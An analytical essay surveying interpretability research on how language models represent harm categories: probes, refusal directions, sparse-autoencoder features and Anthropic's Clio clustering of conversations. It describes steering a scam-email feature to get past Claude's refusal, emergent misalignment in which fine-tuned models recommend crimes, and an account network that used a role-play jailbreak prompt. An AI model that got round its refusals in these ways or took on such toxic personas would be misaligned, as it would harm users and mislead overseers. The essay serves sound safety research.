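Now put the cosines in a grid with n rows and n columns, with 1 where a direction meets itself and c everywhere else. Every row adds up to 1 + (n − 1)c. If c is positive, this sum is the grid's largest eigenvalue, which measures how much of the directions' combined squared length lies along the one axis that fits them best. That axis is called the top component. The combined squared length, or variance, is n, so the top component's share is:

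(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

The other n − 1 axes divide the rest equally. The table gives the top component's share for 6 directions (the number of moral foundations), 11 (the number of kinds of refusal) and 55 (the number of kinds of harmful question).

| Cosine between each pair | 6 directions | 11 directions | 55 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| **0.25** | 38% | 32% | 26% |
| **0.5** | 58% | 55% | 51% |
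| **0.8** | 83% | 82% | 80% |
| **0.96** | 97% | 96% | 96% |

Shah and colleagues measured this share instead of the angles. The top component held at least 95% of the variance in all but one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. According to the formula, 55 directions need an average cosine of about 0.95 to reach that share, or an angle of about 18 degrees. This assumes that the probes' weight vectors have similar lengths, since a few very long ones could raise the share. One direction also dominated in a second model, Qwen2 7B, but less strongly.

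The probes responded to similar words, too. Shah and colleagues listed, for each of certain probes, the ten words in a set of web texts that triggered it most strongly. The lists for "weapon" in one layer and "data theft" in another have nine words in common. These include "security", but also "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the", so harm can't be the only thing the probes share.

The model also encodes information about harm outside the dominant direction. The researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87. The new probes also had a dominant direction, which accounted for at least 84% of the variance in every layer. The new probes' accuracy isn't very surprising, because each was trained on only 20 prompts, with 4,096 numbers per activation, so many directions could probably have separated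 the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

Even 55 nearly identical directions can form meaningful clusters, because k-means depends on the distances between directions, and the part they share cancels out when one is subtracted from another. The near-zero adjusted Rand index (ARI) for these probes therefore reflects their unshared parts, which hold at most about 5% of the variance. If the unshared parts were all perpendicular, every pair of probes would be equally far apart and there would be no clusters. Clusters could form only if related probes, such as those for spyware and ransomware, had similar unshared parts.

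The human categories may also have lowered the ARI. The questions come from a dataset that Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) describe in *Language Models Are Homer Simpson!* They took 11 categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, divided each into five subcategories, and used a language model to help write ten questions for each subcategory. The dataset puts "weapon" under illegal activity but "weapon making" under physical harm, and "scamming" under fraud but "investment scams" under economic harm. An algorithm that sensibly grouped these pairs together would have received a lower ARI for doing so.

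Still, five kinds of malicious software have their own category, and their probes should have stayed together if the parts that the probes don't all share contained much reliable information. With only ten harmful prompts per probe, those parts may be mostly noise.

### How much the harmless examples contribute

Each of these directions is a contrast between texts of interest and harmless texts. If every direction uses the same harmless texts, the peculiarities of those texts affect them all and make the directions more alike.

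To see how large this effect can be, take the arrow between averages described in the first section, and draw one for each harm category from the same harmless average. Let g be the distance from the harmless average to the average of all the harmful texts, and let p be the distance from there to the average of a typical category. Each arrow has a shared part of length g and a private part of length p. If the private parts are perpendicular to one another and to the shared part, the cosine between any two arrows is:

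g² / (g² + p²)

When g and p are equal, the cosine is 0.5, and with 55 categories the top component holds 51% of the variance. A cosine of 0.95 requires g to be about 4.4 times p. But g captures every consistent difference between the harmful and harmless texts, including harm and possibly length, tone and grammar.

Reblitz-Richardson tested how the choice of harmless texts affects the overlap between probes, using six properties unrelated to morality: sentiment, register (such as formal or casual language), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. When every probe used the same 40 neutral statements for comparison, the average cosine between probes was 0.53. When each example had its own neutral counterpart, the average fell to 0.013, though the probes could still identify all six properties. The overlap had therefore come almost entirely from the shared comparison texts.

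Shah and colleagues compared each harm category with ten prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and seem to have used the same ten for every probe. All 55 sample questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues print begin with "How can I", so every probe could have partly learned to recognise questions of that form. The dominant direction may still reflect harm, but we can't tell how much from its 95% share.

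Some overlap can remain in a fairer comparison, as it does among the six moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of sentences, one with moral content and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic. The moral content came from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The average cosine between the six directions was between 0.22 and 0.27, depending on the layer. When the average is 0.26, the top component accounts for 38% of the variance, so most of the variance is in the differences between the foundations.

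This shared part is about 20 times as large as the part shared by the six non-moral properties with matched twins. It may not be specifically moral, because sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also emotional. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control as a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with neutral twins.

The average cosine also depends on how the researcher calculates the directions. In the first layer, it was 0.22 for trained probes but 0.41 for simple differences between averages. Cosines from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, even if the studies used matched texts.

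The equivalent test for harm would pair each harmful question with a harmless one in the same form, such as "How can I create a fake investment fund?" with "How can I create an investment fund?" None of the four studies measured the angles between harm categories this way. I expect the top component would account for well below 95%, but the moral results suggest that some shared part would remain.

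### Harm and refusal

Joad and colleagues studied refusals, which are related to harm but distinct from it. They took 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Seven sets concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crime, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other four contain requests that a model cannot properly answer because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, require abilities it lacks, or treat it as a person. For each set, they calculated the difference between the average activation on 32 prompts that called for a refusal and on 32 benign prompts.

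In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines were typically between 0.4 and 0.6. A clustering algorithm divided the 11 directions into a safety group and a non-safety group. The published cosines average 0.71 within the safety group, 0.64 within the non-safety group and 0.42 between the two groups.

Four of the safety sets come from one benchmark, SorryBench, and resemble the categories of a harm taxonomy: hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice. Their cosines range from 0.73 to 0.92 and average 0.81. By the formula, the top component would hold about 86% of their variance.

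These four directions are still distinguishable. When the researchers recalculated a category's direction from different samples of its prompts, the cosines between the resulting directions averaged 0.98 to 0.99. This is partly because the samples overlap, since any two samples of 32 from the 47 hate-speech prompts must share at least 17. But the average was just as high for crime, which had 128 prompts, so its samples would usually overlap less.

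The comparison texts also matter. Ten of the 11 directions used benign prompts from the same dataset, WildGuardMix. The safety set that also came from WildGuardMix has an average cosine of 0.24 with the four non-safety sets, while the safety set from CoCoNot, the benchmark that supplied all four non-safety sets, averages 0.64. Much of this gap probably comes from how CoCoNot's prompts are written. But the CoCoNot safety set still joined the safety group, so the benchmarks do not fully determine the groups.

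Subject matter is a less likely explanation. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of each prompt without knowing which set it came from. Most subjects appeared in many of the sets, and politics and law appeared in all 11. But a subject can appear in every set and still be much more common in some than in others.

Incomplete requests are not harmful, so their overlap with the safety sets suggests that part of what the directions share is refusal rather than harm. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, provide better evidence because they matched their prompts closely. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts. One prompt in each group asks for something the model cannot know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something it should not provide, such as a real person's private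 number. The other two are answerable versions of these requests.

The directions for refusing harmful requests and refusing unanswerable questions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, measured at the layer where they were most alike. A detector that relied on what the two directions share might therefore flag unanswerable questions as harmful.

Despite this much overlap, the two kinds are not interchangeable. A probe trained on safety refusals distinguished the unknowable requests from their answerable versions with 81–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on the unknowable requests was only 58–63% accurate on the safety ones, where guessing would give 50%. The cosine between two directions could not have revealed this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever direction comes first.

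### Parameters shared across types of harm

To learn what a model needs to produce harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues identified parameters that mattered for one type of harmful answer but not for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. They then tested the model on a different type, after removing any training examples that belonged to both. For example, if the test was on privacy, they excluded requests for malware that steals personal data from the malware examples.

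For almost all pairs of harm types, disabling the parameters identified from one type also reduced the other. Disabling the malware parameters, for example, substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The parameters for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, while those for answering trivia questions barely overlapped with the harmful sets. Trivia answers are short and factual, so some of that contrast could reflect the form of the answers. But the researchers had already excluded parameters important for following ordinary instructions, so form is less likely to be the whole explanation.

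This is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than cosine similarity, because it shows that several types of harmful answer depend on the same parameters. Each type could still depend on other parameters too, including some of its own. Orgad and colleagues similarly describe the shared parameters as necessary but not sufficient.

The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. The parameters for producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm were largely separate. The shared parameters therefore reveal little about how a model distinguishes fraud from self-harm when it reads a request, which is what matters for a detector.

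Safety training may help create the shared mechanism. The harmful-answer parameters were easier to separate from ordinary abilities in safety-trained models than in models that had only learned to predict text. Across versions of OLMo 3 7B, the separation clearly went beyond refusal alone only when developers began training the model to prefer some answers over others. Disabling the parameters also made models refuse harmless questions about finance more often. These results would make sense if safety training teaches a model to treat many topics alike because a policy requires refusing them all. In that case, human rules would partly explain why a chatbot represents harm as one thing.

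Some shared structure appears without safety training, though. Reblitz-Richardson studied models trained only to predict text. In one of them, the average cosine between the moral directions rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then declined slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000.

### Categories that are readable but not dominant

A harm category can be readable from a model's activations even when it isn't the largest difference between them. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Fraud and self-harm requests differ by 2 on the first number, and instructions and stories differ by 10 on the second, so the four combinations are at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 10) and (2, 10).

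A probe trained to separate fraud from self-harm can do so without error using only the first number. K-means with two clusters groups the data to minimize the total squared distance from the cluster centres. That total is 100 for grouping by harm and 4 for grouping by format, so k-means groups by format.

Reblitz-Richardson found a similar pattern with the moral foundations. The probe for each foundation reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, but each test had only 16 sentences, so the true accuracy could be nearer 80%. These probes separated moral sentences from neutral ones. They were not tested on telling one foundation from another, but their distinct directions suggest that this would often be possible.

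The study then clustered the activations of the moral sentences in OLMo 2 7B without using the foundation labels. It tried two clustering methods and used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, from two to eight. The adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the clusters and the six foundations was at most 0.032 in any layer, and near zero in most.

With two clusters, even a perfect division of the foundations into two groups of three would have an AMI of only about 0.56. The observed scores are too far below that limit for the number of clusters to explain them. The silhouette scores were also low, at 0.06 to 0.08, so the activations had no clear clusters of any kind.

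Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the clustering picked up the shared moral component instead of the foundations. That seems doubtful, because every sentence in this test was moral, and a component they all share can divide them only if its strength varies. The clusters more likely reflect topic or phrasing. Subtracting the activation of each sentence's neutral counterpart before clustering would help test this, because it should remove most of what the two sentences have in common.

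In a separate test, the six directions did not form the theory's two predicted groups in any layer. The theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. In the smaller OLMo 2 model, care and sanctity were the most consistent pair, appearing together in 10 of 16 layers, although the theory separates them.

This test could not have produced a significant result at the usual threshold of 0.05. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the p-value would have been 0.10 even if the predicted split had fitted best. In the smaller model, the p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80, and the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth of the ten. These results don't support the theory's two groups, but they don't rule out a weak tendency towards them. The AMI result is unaffected because it came from individual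 sentences and did not use this test.

Some texts involve two foundations, and many of the harmful questions in Kour and colleagues' study likewise fitted more than one label. Reblitz-Richardson also calculated directions for 15 kinds of dilemma, such as care against authority. The two relevant foundations accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, and unrelated foundations for about 4%. Much of the remainder may reflect style, since the dilemmas were short narratives and the other sentences were plain statements. If harm categories behave similarly, a model may not represent a request that involves both malware and privacy as a simple combination of the two.

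The moral foundations are not a harm taxonomy, and clustering might recover a harm taxonomy better. Requests about drugs usually share a subject, while sentences about loyalty may not, since a betrayal can happen in a family, an army or a company. Drugs, weapons and self-harm could therefore account for some of the larger differences in a model's activations. Misinformation would probably be scattered across clusters, as it was when crowdworkers' attacks were clustered.

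None of the four studies clustered the activations of harmful prompts and compared the clusters with harm labels. But they show why a detector's success at detecting harm is poor evidence that it will rediscover the categories of harm. Comparing harmful prompts with ordinary ones shows what the harmful prompts have in common, which helps to flag them but not to sort them. Clustering only the harmful prompts removes that common part, but the largest remaining differences may be in subject or style rather than in type of harm.

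## Do features learned without labels follow human categories?

Clustering puts each request in a single group, so a request for malware that steals private photos has to count as either hacking or a privacy violation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe the same request with several features at once. SAEs also learn features without harm labels, so they seem well suited to testing whether human harm categories emerge on their own.

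A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have millions of features, and researchers usually find the harmful ones by searching for harms they already have in mind. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends SAEs for finding unknown concepts, separates tasks in which a concept is an input from tasks in which it is an output. If a researcher looks for a fraud feature and finds one, fraud was an input. This shows that the model represents something like fraud, but an unguided search might have divided the same texts differently.

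### How a feature gets its name

A feature's name is a short description, such as "scam emails", that a person or a language model writes after reading the texts that activate it most. To test the description, researchers give a language model the description and some new texts, ask it to predict where the feature will be active, and calculate the correlation between its predictions and the feature's actual activity. Suppose a text has four segments and the feature is active in the first, third and fourth. If the model predicts activity in only the first and third, the correlation is 0.58.

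The score depends heavily on which model writes the description. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of harm-related features, compared three models and counted a feature as interpretable if its description scored above 0.2. DeepSeek-R1's descriptions passed 80% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 72% and QwQ-32B's 43%. Even DeepSeek-R1's descriptions averaged only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough guides to what the features do. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) avoided choosing features by their descriptions for a similar reason.

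Naming the features can also reintroduce a human taxonomy. *ConceptGuard* (2025), which uses SAE features to detect jailbreaks, gave its labelling model a predefined list that included discrimination, misinformation and cybercrime. It then used a second prompt to get broader categories, with "Hate Speech and Discrimination" as an example, and one of the resulting categories had that same name.

Researchers can compare features with human categories without naming the features, by checking which harm categories activate each one. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) did this for features that affect refusals in a Llama model, using the categories of the CoCoNot benchmark. Most were active on "Dangerous or Sensitive Topics", often along with at least one other category. But the study treated a feature as active on a category if its activity was above zero, so a feature that responded strongly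 to one category and faintly to three others would have counted as covering all four.

### What Anthropic looked for in 2024

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that SAEs could find interpretable features in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, although some 65% of them stayed inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens. They reported several kinds of feature that might matter for safety:

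| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Unsafe code** | Security vulnerabilities, bugs, backdoors |
| **Bias** | Hatred and slurs, awareness of gender bias in professions |
| **Sycophancy** | Flattery, sarcastic praise |
| **Deception and power-seeking** | Secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, self-improving AI |
| **Dangerous or criminal content** | Biological weapons, scam emails |

Hate, weapons and fraud also appear in most harm taxonomies. Treacherous turns and self-improving AI are more typical concerns of AI safety researchers, and they are probably in the table because of how the team searched. There were too many features to inspect, so the researchers mainly wrote prompts about a concept and looked at which features were most active. Sometimes they had Claude write the prompts, for example about AIs that pretend to be good. The researchers therefore found most of the features in the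 table by searching for specific concepts. We can infer little about Claude from the absence of defamation, because they may not have searched for it.

The researchers' interests may also have influenced the names. The sample texts for "treacherous turns" include a company that changes its behaviour once a takeover is complete and a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession. A fraud investigator might have called the same feature "broken promises".

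Some findings look more like discoveries. The SAE learned the backdoor feature from text alone, but the feature was also active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. A usage policy would probably put software backdoors under hacking and hidden cameras under privacy, but this feature seems to group them by concealment.

Templeton and colleagues also found a general harm feature. It contributed more than any other feature to the word "cannot" when Claude began to refuse a request for methamphetamine instructions. The feature was also active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. This finding fits the evidence in the previous section that models represent different harms partly in a shared way, although it comes from a single prompt.

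Templeton and colleagues tested whether features did what their names suggested by setting them to artificially high values. With the scam-email feature turned up, Claude wrote a scam email it would normally have refused to write. This is good evidence that the feature has something to do with scams, but it doesn't show how much of the category the feature covers, because a feature could be active only on scam emails and still miss most of them. The team found it difficult to measure how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present.

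### What 309 pornography features divide

Safe-SAIL is a more systematic search. Weng and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, and published descriptions of 1,758 features in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror. AILuminate has no hazard category for politics, a domain that includes cults in Safe-SAIL.

The researchers trained the SAEs without labels, but on queries and replies they had collected from the four domains, so the domains shaped the study from the start. To find relevant features, they had a language model rewrite each harmful query to remove one concept while changing as little else as possible. One rewrite turned an obscene insult into a polite question about the other person's behaviour.

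The researchers kept a feature if it passed two tests. Its precision, the share of its active cases that came from the original queries and not the rewrites, had to be above 0.75. Its recall, the share of the original queries on which it was active, had to be above 0.2. Here is how three invented features would do on 100 insults and their 100 rewrites:

| What the feature responds to | Active on insults | Active on rewrites | Precision | Recall | Result |
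|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swear words** | 40 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.40 | Kept |
| **Fictional dialogue** | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Dropped |
| **One rare slur** | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | Dropped |

The second row matters most for the comparison with human taxonomies. Because the rewrites preserve format and framing, a feature for fiction will usually be active on both versions and score about 0.5. This filter could keep features that match the rows (fraud, hacking and self-harm) of the table of nine requests in the first section, but would tend to discard features that match the columns.

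Of the features that passed, 309 relate to pornography. They come from SAEs for five layers of the model, so several may represent the same distinction at different layers. Weng and colleagues mapped adult-content features from one of these layers. The labels include website addresses, platforms, tags and titles, slang for sex workers, and Chinese-language classification tags.

These divisions are finer than most policies need and are based on different distinctions. Anthropic's policy prohibits sexually explicit content in general, so it makes no difference whether a request mentions a tag or a platform. OpenAI's policy distinguishes content by violence, consent and the involvement of children, but none of the labels on the map mentions violence or consent. The features would be more useful for finding adult sites that evade filters. One of them, for example, responds to number codes such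 as 69 and 91 that Chinese sites use in place of explicit words.

The map also includes "women's social roles" and "terms related to women". These probably reflect how often words about women appear near pornography in the data, so it would be a mistake to read them as newly discovered kinds of harm.

The number of safety features found also depends on the SAE's settings, not just on the model. In one layer, the researchers found 366 safety features when they let an SAE use 20 features at a time. With 200 they found 1,160, with 1,000 they found 264, and with 2,000 they found none. They suggest that an SAE with too many active features spreads rare concepts, such as those related to safety, across features that also represent other things. Safe-SAIL therefore discovered its finer divisions, but within domains the researchers had looked up, and the level of detail depended on the settings.

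A single feature may also cover only part of a category. Weng and colleagues asked the model about 20 pornographic websites and tracked three relevant features. The model confidently identified OnlyFans as an adult site even though all three features were almost inactive, so it must have relied on something else.

A harm category may also correspond to a combination of features. In a case study of a request about selling a child, features for "child" and "sell" were active in early layers, followed by features for transactions and sexual exploitation, and the model refused. The transaction feature does not indicate harm on its own. With a Hindi prompt, the exploitation features were weak or inactive, and the model did not refuse. This single case suggests that comparing categories with one feature at a time could miss some matches.

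### Why a broad feature can miss its own subcategories

Suppose an SAE has a feature for fraud and a narrower one for investment scams. Both apply to an investment scam, but SAE training discourages unnecessary activity. If the narrow feature already captures what investment scams share with other fraud, the SAE can reconstruct the activations without the fraud feature, which may then stay inactive. Researchers call this absorption. If 40 of 100 fraud texts were investment scams, the fraud feature might be active on only the other 60, and a researcher who tested only that feature would conclude that the model's category of fraud was incomplete.

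Grandien and colleagues found that absorption is a central problem for concept hierarchies in SAEs. They trained six kinds of SAE on image data and linked a narrow feature to a broader one if the broader feature was usually active when the narrow one was. In a standard SAE, about a third of the features were part of the resulting hierarchy. The narrower features were mostly more specific than their parents, and features with the same parent tended to be related.

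The strength of the activity was less orderly. When parent and child were both active, a stronger child often went with a weaker parent. The researchers call this "soft" absorption. A fraud feature might then be only faintly active on the clearest investment scams, so a detector that applied a fixed threshold to it would miss them.

Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. That would be enough for many harm taxonomies, including MIT's seven domains and 24 subdomains, so the lack of depth matters less than the inconsistent activity. Building a hierarchy into the SAE in advance made the parent features reliably active with their children, but the children were often more abstract than the parents or had no clear meaning.

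One of the learned hierarchies put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables under a single parent. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the image model's training on captions, in which "pool" has several meanings. An SAE for text could make a similar mistake and group dog grooming with child grooming. But the study used only images, so we don't know how often this happens with harmful text.

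### Moral features chosen from labelled scenarios

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied text, though their categories were moral concerns and not harms. They used five foundations from Moral Foundations Theory, with about 200 short scenarios for each. For each foundation, they calculated a direction that separated its scenarios from breaches of ordinary social norms. They then selected the ten SAE features whose directions were closest to it and had GPT-5.1 describe the web texts that most activated those features.

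The method started with the foundations and searched for features that matched them. Selecting the ten closest features will always return ten, even if none is very close. The results therefore don't conflict with those in the previous section, where clustering without labels failed to recover the foundations.

No one specified the divisions within a foundation in advance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features for care formed one group about physical suffering and another about emotional distress. This split somewhat resembles the distinction between violence and harassment in some harm taxonomies. It is tentative because it is based on a small number of features, with descriptions written by a language model and checked by people.

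Yu and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. In four models, they adjusted the ten features for each foundation and measured how much the models' answers to a moral questionnaire changed. In 17 of 20 cases, this changed the answers more than adjusting the model along the foundation's overall direction. The selected features evidently affect the models' answers, but features selected for a different list of moral concerns might be equally effective.

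### Grouping by character

The best candidate for a grouping that doesn't come from a policy is in research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, after OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

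Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside the model:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the training.
2. They selected 1,000 features on the basis of how much their activity had increased.
3. They turned up each of these features in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that produced the most misbehaviour.
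4. They examined the texts that activated those ten and named them.

The strongest feature, labeled "toxic persona", was active mostly on quotations from morally dubious characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Several others concerned sarcasm, including in advice and fiction. The rest included features for understatement, scathing reviews and first-person narrative. None was named after a subject such as fraud, weapons or self-harm. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) also reports features that cut across subjects. A language model's descriptions of ten refusal-related features divided harm by action, framing and type of content.

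Wang and colleagues' features help explain why training a model on bad advice about cars can lead it to suggest bank robbery. The same sort of character might offer both, though a policy would treat them as unrelated subjects. The characters differ in how they misbehave. Turning up the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while turning up a feature for satire produced factual errors.

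This grouping would be of little use to a moderator, since a fraudulent email is still fraudulent if its tone is sincere. It could be more useful to a developer checking whether training has gone wrong. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the researchers' behavioural tests still showed no misalignment at that level.

The search was only partly unsupervised. The researchers already knew that the model misbehaved, chose prompts likely to reveal the misbehaviour, and used a grader to decide which features mattered. But they did not supply harm categories, and the initial ranking did not depend on what the features meant. When they repeated the ranking using the training data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Wang and colleagues caution that they don't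 know how well the later steps would work without a known misbehaviour to test for.

Sarcasm might partly be an artifact of the training data. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice, and the obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Two of the sarcasm features were more active in models trained on these answers, while the understatement feature was more active in models trained on subtly wrong answers.

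A follow-up study provides some evidence against this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Features for sarcasm still became more active in all four models, along with features for jailbreaks, manipulation and role play. Features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active.

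However, most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to misbehaviour, and many concerned the structure of a conversation. The researchers read the feature descriptions and chose about 30 candidates per model by hand, prioritising the kinds of feature that earlier studies had found. At this stage they were searching for features related to personas, much as other researchers search for features related to fraud.

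Their choices were still better than chance. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues compared the chosen features with 50 picked at random from those that had increased most. Turning up a chosen feature produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% or less for a random one. The strongest feature in the fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, resembled OpenAI's toxic persona and produced misaligned answers 62% of the time.

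"Toxic persona" may be too broad a category. In Gemma 2, the three most effective features each produced a different character in response to the same prompt: a megalomaniac who demanded worship, a moraliser about gender roles, and a political agitator.

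## What do clusters of real conversations show about a lab's policy?

Most of the text in the studies so far came from benchmarks, crowdworkers or language models. A company that runs a chatbot can instead cluster what its users ask for and compare the clusters with the policy it enforces. Anthropic described how it does this in its December 2024 paper on Clio.

### From conversations to named clusters

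The first section introduced Clio briefly. In more detail, it works like this:

1. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user's overall request is, in at most two sentences.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into 768 numbers, and k-means groups the answers.
3. For each cluster, Claude reads 50 answers from inside it and 50 similar answers from outside it, then writes a title and description that distinguish the two sets.
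4. Claude proposes broader categories for the clusters, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to a category. It repeats this until the top level is short enough for a person to browse.

The question in the first step largely determines what the clusters are about. A question about the user's request will produce clusters that mostly follow tasks and subjects, while a question about the user's writing style would produce quite different ones. An analyst could group the nine requests in the table by either row or column by changing one sentence.

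Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as forming a continuous range, which k-means divides into useful groups of similar ones. They don't claim that these clusters are natural kinds. A boundary between two clusters of misuse is therefore weak evidence that misuse itself divides there.

They also tested Clio on 19,488 synthetic harmful conversations in 18 categories, such as making illegal drugs and dangerous home medical procedures. The accuracy was 84%, compared with 94% for the ordinary synthetic conversations described earlier. In both tests, Clio formed small clusters on its own, then the researchers supplied the true categories and Claude assigned each cluster to the best fit. The accuracy shows that the small clusters rarely mixed categories, but it doesn't show that Clio would have produced the same list. When Clio built the top-level categories without the list, they were sensible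 but didn't match it exactly. For example, Clio put the largest share of the academic cheating conversations in a category about cheating and avoiding detection, and the next largest in one about unethical or falsified research.

Clio can also merge categories that policies usually separate. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations, it produced a large cluster titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". Many people in that collection were testing what the models would say, so Clio may have grouped these conversations more by purpose than by subject.

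### Comparing clusters with safety classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to flag conversations that may break its usage policy. To look for errors in these classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues clustered 500,000 conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a concern score from 1 (benign) to 5 (needs immediate review). For each cluster, the researchers compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so either measure accounts statistically for about half (0.71²) of the variation in the other.

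The researchers treated the concern score as the truth about what the classifiers should have flagged, but the score is a model's judgement. They tested it on 200 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. Half of those conversations were drawn from ones that Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged. Such a sample makes agreement easier, because telling a threat from a chat about films is easier than ranking two borderline requests. The correlation would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

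The rater's instructions also contain some human categories. They give potential self-harm as an example of a 4, and explicit threats of violence or illegal activities as an example of a 5. A harm that is neither violent nor illegal might get a low score. If the classifiers also failed to flag it, the two measures would agree, and the cluster would count towards the correlation. Anthropic developed both the classifiers and the rater, so both may well miss some of the same harms.

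Averages can also hide disagreement within a cluster. Suppose 30 of the 100 conversations in a cluster are harmful, and the classifiers flag 30 others. The shares match, but the classifiers have caught none of the harmful conversations. The correlation of 0.71 therefore doesn't measure how accurate the classifiers are on individual conversations.

### What each mismatch reveals

A mismatch could mean that the policy lacks a category, or that the classifiers apply an existing category badly. It could also mean that checking one conversation at a time is the wrong unit of analysis, because the harm only exists across many conversations. Here is how I would sort the main cases that Anthropic has published:

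| | What happened | Relevant rule | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Résumé advice** | Wrongly flagged | Ban on targeting and tracking people | Badly applied category |
| **Dungeons & Dragons statistics** | Wrongly flagged | None broken | Badly applied category |
| **Security-related programming** | Wrongly flagged, according to the concern score | Ban on hacking, with exceptions | Badly applied category, or unclear from the text |
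| **Translations of sexual content** | Often missed | Ban on sexually explicit content | Badly applied category |
| **Search-engine spam** | No single conversation in violation | Ban on coordinated abuse | Wrong unit of analysis |

Résumés contain a lot of personal information, and Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the classifiers associated it with tracking someone. In the Dungeons & Dragons conversations, players discussed their creatures' combat statistics, and the classifiers were presumably triggered by words about weapons and damage. The policy is not at fault in either case. Clustering helps find such errors because it groups many similar false alarms, whereas a reviewer who saw a single flagged résumé might dismiss it as a fluke.

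The programming questions are harder to judge. Anthropic's current policy permits security research on systems that the user owns or is authorised to test, but the owner of a network and an intruder could ask the same question about it. Neither the classifiers nor the concern score could tell them apart, so some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

Translating explicit material breaks the same rule as writing it, so the translations aren't evidence of a missing category either. The classifiers may have treated translation as a harmless language task whatever the text was about. Tamkin and colleagues also list two clusters of fiction as possible misses. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role play. But a title describes a cluster as a whole, so some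 of the unflagged conversations may have been acceptable.

None of these cases reveals a missing category, but this is only weak evidence that the policy was complete. The comparison would expose a missing category only if the rater recognised the harm, and Anthropic chose which examples to publish. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports that researchers complain that AI companies release only the usage data they want others to see. Outsiders can study public chat datasets or build taxonomies from public posts about AI harm, but they can't check a company's private conversations.

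### Harms visible only across accounts

The spam case began with a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, on the same topic but from many accounts. An honest shop owner might have sent any one of them, so the clues were the size of the cluster and the number of accounts. Anthropic's staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they belonged to an automated network, and removed them. Each conversation would probably have had a low concern score, so comparing scores with flags would not have exposed the network.

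Tamkin and colleagues note in a summary of the paper that Anthropic's policy already prohibited this kind of coordinated abuse. However, a classifier that reads one conversation at a time could not apply that category.

Accounts in a second network all used one complex prompt to get sexually explicit role play from Claude. Each of these conversations did break a rule, but Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for a single such violation, and it removed these accounts for coordinating. So the same conversations count as sexual content when staff review them one at a time and as coordinated abuse when staff review the accounts together. Anthropic's current guidance on AI agents lists several forms of coordinated abuse under "scaled abuse", including click farming and using multiple accounts to evade detection.

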